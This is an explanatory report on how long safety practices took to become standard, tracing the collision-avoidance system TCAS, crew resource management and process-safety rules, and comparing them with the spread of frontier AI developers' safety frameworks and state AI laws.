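# How Long Safety Practices Took to Become Standard in Aviation, the Process Industries and AI

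## When does a safety practice count as standard?

A safety practice is a device, method, training programme or management system for preventing or limiting harm. Many begin in one organisation, spread through an industry by imitation and advice, and eventually become legal requirements. The time this takes varies widely. This timing matters now for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the models keep improving while developers and governments work out which safeguards to require.

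Four older cases come from aviation and the process industries (makers of chemicals, fuels and similar products). The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is cockpit equipment that warns of nearby aircraft; its second version, TCAS II, also gives instructions to climb or descend. Crew resource management, or CRM, trains flight crews in communication, leadership and shared decisions. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines a plant's design for possible deviations from its intended operation, such as a flow that stops or runs backwards. Process safety management, or PSM, is a set of linked management duties for preventing releases of dangerous chemicals.

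Frontier AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and have people probe them for weaknesses. Since 2023, several have voluntarily published frontier safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling their most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

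The cases are comparable because in each, private firms run a complicated technology that can badly hurt outsiders, and those firms understand it better than any regulator does. The older industries have also been through the whole process, from invention to law. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points to the standards and duties that other safety-critical industries have and frontier AI lacks. Car makers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. British law requires offshore operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run. The comparison is limited because a refinery does a known job for decades, whereas a frontier model has no single job and its developer may replace it within months.

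### Six milestones

An adoption lag is the time between two named milestones in a practice's spread. Six milestones cover most histories.

| Milestone | What fixes the date | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | An investigator, engineer or official describes the danger in writing | 1960 |
| First working use | Someone relies on the practice in real operations, not just in a proposal or prototype | 1966 |
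| First sharing outside the originating organisation | Other organisations can learn, buy or copy it | 1971 |
| Industry guidance or consensus standard | An industry or professional body recommends it | 1980 |
| Mandate adopted | A legislature or agency makes it a binding requirement | 1985 |
| Compliance date | Everyone the mandate covers must now meet it | 1990 |

The last column gives dates for an imaginary sensor that shuts down a grain dryer before the dust inside catches fire. A fire investigator worked out the cause in 1960, one mill fitted a sensor in 1966, and its engineer published the design in 1971. The millers' association recommended the sensor in 1980. The government adopted a rule in 1985 and gave mills until 1990 to comply.

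Someone who wants to show that the country was slow to protect mill workers can count from the investigator's report to the compliance date and get 30 years. A defender of the regulator can count from the association's advice to the rule and get five. An economist interested in how inventions spread might count from the first working sensor to the rule and get 19. All three figures are correct, but it is a mistake to conclude that an industry with a figure of five years moved faster than one with a figure of 30 when the two were counted between different events.

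Something similar has happened in medicine, where people often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few of them comparable. Three arrived at 17 years but measured different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first figure was a sum of averages from other studies, and Morris and colleagues estimated that the range in just one component could raise the total to 23 years. The assumed lag also affects estimates of the return on research. Economists who assumed 17 years estimated that British cardiovascular research returns 9% a year in health benefits.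 The estimate would be 13% with a lag of ten years and 6% with a lag of 25.

Real histories are less tidy than the mill's. A legislature can require a practice before any trade body has written guidance on it, and one practice can have several mandates in different countries or states. The date of recognition is probably the easiest to dispute, because after a disaster people can usually find an earlier warning that somebody ignored. The two legal dates are firmer but easy to confuse. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was enacted in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, as Zhu (2026) records in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks. The gap between enactment and effect was short in that case, but it can run to years where firms have to buy and install equipment.

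### Custom, guidance, consensus standards and law

A practice can have some authority long before a legislature considers it. A custom is what most firms in a trade do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Guidance is written advice. A consensus standard is a technical document that an industry or professional body has agreed on, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A mandate is a legally binding requirement.

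Voluntary documents can still have legal weight. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2024), tells firms that its guidance is not compulsory, but that following it will normally be enough to comply with the law. Its Approved Codes of Practice have more legal force. If a prosecutor proves that a firm departed from the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE inspectors also recognise "good practice" from other sources, including standards bodies, trade federations and the unwritten but well-established habits of a sector. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) instructs inspectors to expect good practice as a minimum, and notes that it changes as technology, costs and knowledge change. A British firm can therefore be under strong pressure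 to adopt a practice that no regulation names. However, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* warns inspectors that good practice may not exist for some hazards.

Under American policy, consensus standards can become part of the law. The Office of Management and Budget (1998), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, judged such standards often suitable for regulation and government purchasing. A later OMB revision of the policy is meant to minimise agencies' reliance on standards unique to government. Where an agency follows that advice, much of the text of a mandate may have been written years before it became mandatory.

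Custom is the hardest of these to date, as an American shipping case shows. In March 1928 two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The masters' own radio sets did not work, so neither man heard the forecast that would have sent him to shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that the trade had not yet generally adopted radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) agreed, since only one line supplied them, but still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting devices already on the market, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. The trial judge had also held the tugs liable but, according to a published brief of the case, had found that almost all coastwise tugs used radio. Because two courts could disagree about whether a custom existed on the same tugs, a historian's claim that some practice "had become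 standard by 1975" is an opinion unless it names a document.

### What a rule can require

Mandates also differ in how much choice they leave the firm. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as a particular type of valve or an inspection at fixed intervals. A performance-based rule specifies the required result or process and lets the firm choose the method.

The label "performance-based" causes trouble because it is used both for rules that require results and for rules that require processes. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) reports that many members of its committee first assumed that performance-based rules held firms to safety outcomes. A cap on a power plant's sulphur emissions holds the operator to an outcome, which it may meet by burning cleaner coal or fitting scrubbers. But officials also applied the term to rules that require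 a safety management programme and seldom limit the number of accidents. The committee observed that these rules are prescriptive in their own way, since they specify how a firm must manage itself.

The committee classified rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to the problem or the whole problem. The valve is a means aimed at one contributor, and the sulphur cap is an end aimed at one contributor. A duty to analyse risks and run a safety programme is a means aimed at the whole problem. A duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards is an end aimed at the whole problem, and it is enforced mainly through penalties after something has gone wrong. The committee saw no reason to think any one design was inherently more effective than another.

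Under this scheme, a duty to carry TCAS falls into the same category as the valve. PSM falls mostly into the same category as the duty to analyse risks, although *Regulatory approaches*, a comparison of American and other industrial safety law, calls the American PSM rules a combination of prescriptive and performance-based requirements. California's AI law looks much more like PSM than TCAS. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the statute relies on frontier AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say.

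A legislature can pass a management rule without knowing which technical measures work, so such rules will probably arrive sooner than equipment rules. Management rules are also harder to check, because an inspector needs more expertise and time to judge whether a risk analysis is any good than to see whether a cockpit contains a required device. On the day each is adopted, a management rule that came quickly and an equipment rule that came slowly may protect the public about equally well.

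### Breadth, depth and effect

Breadth is how many firms have adopted a practice, depth is how fully they carry it out, and effect is whether harm falls as a result. Breadth is the easiest to count, but wide adoption doesn't mean that firms carry out the practice fully or that it reduces harm.

Surgical checklists are a warning against this. In a study published in 2009, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of operations, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%, after hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks. The Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists from July 2010, and almost all of its large community hospitals later reported compliance of 99% or 100%, which is about as widespread as a safety practice can become.

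*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patient outcomes in about 109,000 procedures before 101 hospitals introduced checklists with outcomes in about 106,000 procedures afterwards. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The data are consistent with a modest benefit, a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything like the near-halving in the 2009 study.

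Superficial use of the checklist may be part of the explanation. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes 51 operations observed at a large Canadian teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon made the first cut. The form recorded a debriefing at the end of each operation, but the observers rarely saw one and the nurses agreed that debriefings never happened. The hospital had a target of complete charts and managers followed up on empty boxes, but nobody audited the figures it sent to the province. The study covers one hospital, years after the Ontario data, so it cannot settle why deaths did not fall further. It does show how a hospital can report 100% compliance while staff skip parts of the checklist.

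A practice can also be broad and deep and still not work. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, a drug that doctors widely gave to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

For frontier AI, breadth is again the easiest to establish, as Zhu counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. Depth looks less certain. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The share drops to just under half when wholly new commitments are included. The coding relied on language models, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. The wording of a commitment is also only a rough guide to what a company does. Effect is even harder to establish, because the frameworks mostly address severe and rare harms, and a few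 years without such harms are weak evidence that the frameworks work.

### The practices that never spread

TCAS, CRM, HAZOP and PSM are well known because they succeeded, so a lag calculated from them describes how long successful practices take to become standard. A practice that was invented in the same decade but never adopted has no compliance date. It drops out of the average, which then looks shorter than the wait an inventor should have expected. One row in Morris and colleagues' table shows how much including failures can change the result. It gives the time from ethical approval to publication for hospital research, and the upper figure for studies with negative or inconclusive results is infinity.

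Research on how innovations spread has much the same gap. Several of the lag studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed start from an established treatment or a famous paper and work backwards. Some research does look at innovations that failed to spread, such as the work on "non-spread" listed in *The unpredictable journeys of spreading, sustaining and scaling healthcare innovations*. Practices that spread and then lapse also get little attention. *RAMESES publication standards*, a guide to writing up research reviews, quotes one review that found almost no studies focused on whether complex service innovations last.

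Leaving out failed proposals distorts conclusions about causes even more than it distorts averages. Even if a disaster came before each of four successful mandates, we can't conclude that disasters produce mandates without also examining disasters after which the proposed remedy failed. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, proposed that the country regulate through safety cases, which had been compulsory for Britain's offshore operators since the 1990s. The United States was still using the PSM rules of 1992 when *Regulatory approaches* appeared.

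## How did airborne collision avoidance become compulsory?

American airlines began a concerted search for a collision warning device after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The final deadline for installing one on their larger passenger aircraft was 30 December 1993. In the intervening 37 years, manufacturers built three systems that were never widely adopted, engineers struggled with radio interference, and Congress set a deadline and then allowed a two-year extension.

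### How TCAS II works

TCAS is a backup for air traffic controllers, who normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. It matters only when that separation has broken down. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) is an insider account of how TCAS works. Kuchar and Drumm worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop the system.

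The equipment broadcasts a radio query once a second. Nearby aircraft reply automatically through their transponders, the same units that reply to air traffic control radar. The equipment calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and uses a directional antenna to get a rough bearing. Most replies also include the aircraft's altitude.

The computer then extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau. In the simplest case, tau is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two jets six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 24 seconds.

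If the computer predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots get a traffic advisory. A voice says "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on a cockpit display. The pilots should look for it but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and they switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS II never recommends a turn, because its bearings are too rough to show whether left or right would be safer.

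To choose the advisory, the computer compares a climb with a descent. For each, it allows five seconds for the pilot to react, followed by a moderate acceleration to 1,500 feet a minute. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point, then looks for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still leaves enough.

In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute towards another aircraft's path and needs to pass at least 400 feet above the other aircraft. The computer tests five instructions: limit the descent to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet a minute, stop descending, or climb. It tells the pilot to slow to 500 feet a minute, the mildest instruction that gives 400 feet of separation. The gain in height is modest. If the closest point were 20 seconds away, the pilot would have 15 seconds left after reacting,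 in which the slower descent would leave the aircraft almost 125 feet higher than if it had not slowed. If the other aircraft were 100 feet higher, the computer would tell the pilot to stop descending, and if it were 200 feet higher, to climb.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units must also avoid telling both to climb or both to descend. They exchange messages through Mode S, a newer kind of transponder that gives each aircraft a unique numerical address. If both units select a climb, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its instruction and the other aircraft's unit switches to a descent.

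TCAS depends on equipment in the other aircraft. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot issue a resolution advisory against one that doesn't report its altitude.

### The search for a workable system

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, traced the early history in *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, the first part of its report *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, followed the airlines' early efforts but began developing and evaluating collision avoidance technology itself only in 1971, after congressional hearings. The three systems it evaluated between 1971 and 1975 gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic.

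The systems also gave a warning only if both aircraft carried the same kind of equipment. *Air Safety*, a 1988 briefing by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, identifies this as their most serious shortcoming and dates the tests slightly later, to 1972–76. Because no aircraft yet carried the equipment, the first airline to buy a system would have got almost nothing for its money. The FAA concluded that the systems would work only if the government made enough owners install them.

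The FAA's own alternative, first demonstrated in 1974, was the Beacon Collision Avoidance System, which used the replies of ordinary transponders. More than 100,000 aircraft, about 65% of the American fleet, already had transponders, so an airline that fitted the new system would have some protection immediately, even if nobody else bought it. The FAA chose this approach in 1976 with the airlines' support.

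Although reusing old equipment made the system easier to sell, it complicated the engineering. Harman's *TCAS* (1989) describes the work at Lincoln Laboratory, where engineers had to build the system without modifying existing transponders. The transponders used signal formats that dated from just after the Second World War and were designed for ground radar.

One difficulty was that a signal between two aircraft also bounces off the land or sea below, and the echo can overlap the original signal and make it unreadable. Some knowledgeable engineers thought this would make the idea impractical. The laboratory flew two instrumented aircraft over cities, deserts, mountains, frozen lakes and the ocean, and found echoes everywhere. Above a calm sea, with antennas on the undersides of the aircraft, the echo could be stronger than the direct signal. The designers therefore added an antenna on top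 of the aircraft and relied mainly on that one.

Overlapping replies were a second difficulty in busy airspace, because older transponders all answer the same query. TCAS can query Mode S transponders one at a time, which avoids the overlap, but most aircraft did not yet have them.

TCAS also shares its frequencies with air traffic control radar, and a transponder answering other aircraft has less time to answer the radar. Engineers limited all nearby TCAS units to a combined 2% of a transponder's time. Each unit estimates how many others are nearby and reduces its power accordingly. However, Kuchar and Drumm note that a unit needs a minimum range to give useful warnings, so the total can still exceed 2% in crowded airspace.

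In 1978 an airliner and a private aircraft collided near San Diego, and the FAA expanded the beacon programme. The version that worked without ground equipment still caused too much interference in dense traffic, and the ground equipment that could solve the problem was expensive. In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, announced an improved version that would need no ground equipment and renamed it TCAS. According to GAO, the FAA expected TCAS II to be available nationwide by mid-1985, but the first commercial systems did not fly until 1990.

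Software and trials caused part of that delay. RTCA, a joint committee of government and industry, published the first performance standards for TCAS II in 1983 and revised them several times. Piedmont Airlines had carried experimental units on two aircraft in 1981–82, but the crews could not see their displays. Pilots in regular airline service first used a TCAS II display in March 1987, on a single Piedmont aircraft and only in visual flight conditions.

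The trials revealed problems with TCAS. In one version of the software, if the other aircraft changed course after a resolution advisory (an instruction to manoeuvre), TCAS could declare the advisory invalid, leaving the crew without guidance. Unnecessary alerts were also a concern because pilots who hear too many may stop obeying them. In 1988, two United Airlines aircraft logged 933 traffic advisories and 68 resolution advisories in 2,066 flight hours, or roughly one resolution advisory every 30 hours. United concluded that TCAS II substantially improved safety but wanted changes to reduce disruptive advisories.

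James Pope, who supported a rival system that did not depend on transponders, thought the wait was unnecessary. He told the FAA that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while it developed TCAS, and that a proven alternative was ready. The FAA replied in its final rule on the equipment, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), that GAO had investigated the allegations twice and found no basis for them. GAO's collision figures also weaken Pope's case. GAO recorded 329 mid-air collisions and 777 deaths in American airspace from 1975 to 1986, but 290 of the collisions involved only general aviation aircraft, mostly private planes. A rival system could have prevented those only if private owners had bought it, and they had little reason to buy one that detected only aircraft carrying the same equipment.

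### The law of 1987

The legal requirement followed a third collision, near Cerritos, California, in 1986. The House was already considering a bill, the *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Act*, when the FAA published a proposal on 26 August 1987. The proposal would give airlines three years from the date of the final rule to fit TCAS II to large passenger aircraft. Before the FAA issued that rule, Congress passed the *Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act of 1987*, which the President signed on 30 December 1987. The Act required TCAS II on every commercial passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats.

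The act set a deadline of 30 December 1991 for airlines to install TCAS II. As quoted in the FAA's final rule, it allowed 18 months for the agency to certify the system and then up to 30 months for airlines to install it, which the FAA treated as a single limit of 48 months. OTA also gives December 1991. Kuchar and Drumm incorrectly give the end of 1992 and say that a later law added one year, when it added two.

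The act also dealt with TCAS's dependence on other aircraft's transponders. Harman reports a 1983 estimate that when an airliner came close to another aircraft, the other aircraft had a transponder in 92% of cases but reported its altitude in only 61%. Without the altitude, TCAS could show pilots the danger but not how to avoid it. According to GAO, the MITRE Corporation, which developed the collision avoidance logic, estimated the risk of a near mid-air collision at one in 100,000 flight hours. TCAS II alone would cut that risk by almost 58%, or by almost 95% if every aircraft without TCAS also had to report its altitude. Congress therefore ordered a rule on altitude reporting as well, and in June 1988 the FAA required it around major airports and above 10,000 feet, a duty that fell largely on private pilots.

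The FAA issued its final rule on TCAS in January 1989. Of the 70 responses to its proposal, 35 raised concerns about the timetable, and the most popular alternative was five years. The agency answered that it could not change a date set by statute. Foreign airlines objected that the United States was requiring the equipment before the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had agreed on a standard.

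The economic case for TCAS II was weaker than the political one. GAO reported that the estimated price of a unit had risen from $50,000–60,000 in 1985 to about $100,000 in 1987, although large orders might bring it back to $60,000. The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost the main airlines $563 million in present value over 15 years. It valued the benefits at between $207 million and $724 million, assuming that two to seven large aircraft would otherwise be in collisions over that period. That is a little over $100 million per collision, so TCAS II would have to prevent five or six collisions to cover its cost. The FAA also thought that some of the benefit came from the altitude-reporting rule. It published the analysis for information only, because Congress had already decided that the equipment was worth having.

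### Equipping a whole fleet at once

A Senate subcommittee doubted that airlines could meet the deadline and asked OTA to investigate. When the report came out in February 1989, no more than two airliners with TCAS II had ever been flying at the same time. Yet airlines' plans implied that the equipped share of the fleet could rise from under 10% to over 80% within 12 months.

The second part of the report, *Implementing TCAS*, calculates that modifying each aircraft would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labour and ground it for about five days. The industry needed around 1,000 more technicians, who were hard to find. Large jets had a long maintenance stop about once every four years, but the timetable left only about two years for installation, so airlines would have to take roughly half the fleet out of service just for this work. The same technicians also had to install windshear warning systems,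 which alert pilots to sudden changes in the wind. Some airlines planned to cut discretionary maintenance or ask for exemptions from other work, such as modifications to ageing aircraft. Rushing the installation of TCAS could therefore have made flying less safe in other ways.

OTA was more worried about how pilots and controllers would react when hundreds of equipped aircraft were in the air together. Nobody could test this in advance, and simulations could predict the number of alerts but not people's reactions to them. In the worst case, airlines would equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault that required major changes to every unit. The long deadline made this more likely because an airline could install the wiring early and delay delivery of the equipment, and payment for it, until late 1991.

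The report compared TCAS II with an earlier device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In December 1974, the FAA gave airlines one year to install the earlier device. False alarms damaged pilots' confidence in it, the FAA extended the deadline by six months, and some airlines still did not comply until the end of 1976. But the rate of crashes into the ground fell sharply. Passengers benefited from a flawed version, which weakens the argument that regulators should wait until a device works well.

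The Office of Technology Assessment proposed that airlines equip 15 to 30% of the fleet, about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, by December 1990, and that the FAA and the industry study the results while installation continued. Congress adopted much of this proposal in *Public Law 101-236*, signed in December 1989, which ordered a one-year evaluation in service and let the FAA extend the installation deadline by up to two years.

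The FAA used the full two years. Its *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) required American airlines with more than 30 affected aircraft to equip 20% of them by 30 December 1990, a figure taken from OTA's recommendation. All American airlines had to reach 50% a year later and 100% by 30 December 1993. Foreign airlines had to meet only the final deadline, because they did not keep particular aircraft for American routes. Some requirement for early installation was probably necessary, because a longer deadline alone would have let airlines put off the work and left nothing to evaluate.

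The six milestones fit TCAS II as follows.

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 1956 at the latest | Grand Canyon collision |
| First working use | March 1987 | Piedmont crew uses the display in regular service, in visual conditions only |
| First sharing outside the originating organisation | 1983 | Manufacturers can work from published standards |
| Consensus standard | 1983 | RTCA publishes the first version |
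| Mandate adopted | 30 December 1987 | Congress requires TCAS II |
| Compliance date | 30 December 1993 | All American passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats |

Unusually, the consensus standard came before the first working use, and the mandate came before anyone could buy a finished unit. The mandate followed the first working use by only nine months, but by then the FAA had been working on transponder-based collision avoidance for more than a decade.

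Requirements for smaller aircraft and in other countries came later. The 1989 rule required commercial aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to carry TCAS I, a simpler version that gives warnings but no instructions, by February 1995. No manufacturer had built one when the FAA issued the rule, and the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS I* (1994) moved the deadline to the end of 1995 because of equipment delays.

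Cargo aircraft were exempt for much longer because the American rules were based on the number of passenger seats. *Air carrier certification and operations* records that an act of April 2000 directed the FAA to require collision avoidance equipment on cargo aircraft above 15,000 kilograms by the end of 2002, with a possible extension of two years. The agency published its final rule, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003), in April 2003, after the original deadline had passed. The longer exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a cargo jet is no less dangerous than a passenger jet to an aircraft it hits.

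ICAO's worldwide mandate began in January 2003. It covered turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kilograms. In January 2005, ICAO lowered the thresholds to 19 seats and 5,700 kilograms. By then, American airlines had been under a full mandate for 11 years.

### How much safer did it make flying?

Kuchar and Drumm measure the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A near collision here means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Their laboratory simulated encounters based on European traffic, each with and without TCAS. When both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed its instructions, the ratio was about 0.02, a fifty-fold reduction in risk. When one pilot did not respond, the ratio rose to 0.23, which is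 more than ten times higher but still a large reduction compared with having no TCAS.

Pilots often did not respond to TCAS as its designers expected. The laboratory monitored the Boston area for about 190 days in 2005–06 and recorded 1,725 resolution advisories. When told to climb, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and as strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or more gently, and 24% went the wrong way. Some of those 24% had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary, which is often reasonable around Boston, where pilots may take responsibility for keeping clear of traffic in sight. Even so, confirming that all these aircraft had TCAS II installed would have shown little about whether pilots followed it.

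The record of actual collisions is encouraging but harder to interpret. By 2007 the worldwide collision rate for jet transports was about one in every 100 million flight hours, roughly a tenth of the rate in 1970, although annual flying had more than quadrupled. But the comparison begins 20 years before the first commercial TCAS unit flew, and radar, computers and the organisation of airspace also improved. OTA pointed out in 1989 that no two airliners under full air traffic control in the United States had collided since 1965. With so few collisions, one more or one fewer changes the rate a lot. Kuchar and Drumm say that TCAS has prevented several catastrophic accidents, which is plausible, but the overall trend cannot show how many. The simulations are better evidence of the equipment's effect, because they hold everything else constant.

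### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units.

Errors at the air traffic control centre had put the two aircraft on a collision course. Forty-three seconds before the impact, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued simultaneous instructions for them to climb and for the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Both TCAS units then repeated their instructions more urgently. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first TCAS instructions.

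When the FAA was drafting its rule in the 1980s, a manufacturer had already told it that TCAS needed a standard, mandatory response to be effective. The FAA replied that this was neither necessary nor appropriate and left the final decision to the pilot. The manufacturer had identified the weakness, although an American rule would not have bound a Russian crew over Germany.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions once the Russian aircraft was descending. But the software of the time, version 7, allowed only the aircraft with the lower address to start a reversal, and that was the Russian one. Its computer kept predicting that the two aircraft would miss each other, because its calculation was based on the Russian crew climbing as instructed. The software would probably not have reversed the instructions even if the DHL aircraft had had the lower address, because a reversal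 required at least 100 feet of vertical separation and the two aircraft stayed closer than that throughout.

Researchers found ten events in European records, including the Überlingen accident, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, no reversal advisory followed, and the result was a collision or a near miss. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision about once every four years.

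Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS check whether its own aircraft was following the instruction, and that it drop the 100-foot condition. With both changes, either aircraft could have triggered a reversal at Überlingen. Lincoln Laboratory simulated similar encounters and found that the proposal increased separation in 92% of the cases where it made any difference. In 22% it turned a near collision into a safe pass, and in 2% it did the opposite.

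Standards bodies included the change in version 7.1 of the software, published in 2008. From December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident, the European Union required that version on airliners already in service. By 2007 the mandate had put TCAS on some 25,000 aircraft, so any correction had to reach thousands of cockpits, a problem OTA had wanted to catch early.

The successor system, ACAS X, replaces version 7's hand-written rules for choosing advisories with tables that a computer calculates in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts. The first standards for ACAS X appeared in 2018.

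## How did crew resource management become compulsory?

The Dutch airline KLM began training its pilots in human factors in the late 1970s. The FAA required crew resource management (CRM) training only after United Airlines had been teaching it for 14 years. American airlines had until March 1998 to train all their pilots, and charter operators had until March 2013. By contrast, Congress ordered the collision-avoidance system TCAS before anyone could buy a finished unit. CRM could spread without a mandate because an airline that trained its own crews did not need other airlines to do the same.

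### The Portland crash

On 28 December 1978, a United DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a loud noise and felt a severe jolt. A corroded part had failed, so the right main gear dropped freely and disabled the switch for its cockpit indicator. Mechanical indicators on top of the wings showed that both main legs were down and locked, and United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. Instead, he circled at 5,000 feet for about an hour while the crew discussed the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing.

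The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published the cockpit conversation in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). About 26 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the captain said 5,000 pounds. The plane had more than 13,000 pounds when it started circling. The captain then told the flight engineer to plan on another 15 minutes. The engineer said this would leave them very low on fuel, but the captain kept to his plan and later sent the engineer to check on the cabin.

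The engineer returned and reported that they had about 3,000 pounds of fuel "and that's it". The captain responded with instructions for the fuel pumps after touchdown. A few minutes later, the first officer warned that they were about to lose an engine. The captain asked why, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." All four engines stopped and the aircraft crashed in a suburb six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people and seriously injuring 23.

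The NTSB found that the crew were properly qualified. It blamed the accident on the captain's failure to watch the fuel and to respond to what the others told him about it. It also faulted the other two crew members, who either did not grasp how serious the situation was or failed to make that clear to him. Nobody had been assigned to monitor the fuel. The first officer had made several indirect comments but gave a direct opinion only after the first engine failed. The NTSB called the crash an example of a recurring problem and recommended that airlines teach captains participative management and the rest of the crew assertiveness.

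### How a course works

CRM teaches crews to divide the work, share what they know and challenge decisions that look wrong. At Portland, a crew trained this way would probably have assigned one person to watch the fuel and agreed on a time to start the approach. The engineer would have told the captain how many minutes of flying were left, not just how many pounds of fuel.

Much of the training consists of small routines. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), an audit of CRM training at the ten major American airlines, gives several examples. A pilot who changes the aircraft's altitude announces the new figure and keeps pointing to the altitude indicator until the other pilot also points to it and repeats the figure. If bad weather forces a flight to divert, the captain has the first officer find the maps and notify the flight attendants and passengers, which leaves the captain free to fly the aircraft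 and talk to controllers.

The FAA described the parts of a good course in *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), the rule that made CRM compulsory. Training starts with classroom lectures, films and discussions. Crews then practise and get feedback, ideally in a flight simulator. In line-oriented flight training, or LOFT, a full crew flies a simulated passenger trip, deals with problems, and afterwards reviews its performance with a trained facilitator, often using a video recording. An airline without a simulator can record its crews acting out a scenario instead. Crews repeat the training throughout their careers, and the FAA expects instructors to include CRM in their other teaching. The most effective courses the FAA knew of gave pilots about 12 hours of initial training and four hours of recurrent training.

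### From a workshop to a rule

The name dates from a workshop NASA held in 1979. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), researchers there traced the human errors behind most airline crashes to poor communication, decisions and leadership. Many of the airlines at the workshop left committed to developing their own training, and United launched the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. KLM's course developed separately, from research that Elwin Edwards published in 1972. At NASA's second workshop, in 1986, a growing number of airlines in the United States and elsewhere reported on their courses.

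The FAA started a programme on human factors training in December 1986, after a recommendation from the NTSB. Eight months later a Northwest Airlines crash killed 156 people, two of them on the ground. Both pilots had taken only 3.5 hours of CRM training, in a classroom in 1983. In their most recent simulator sessions, instructors had trained them as individuals rather than as a crew. The NTSB took the crash as evidence that airlines needed to do much more CRM training, though it could also have counted as evidence against CRM, and made a further recommendation on CRM in June 1988.

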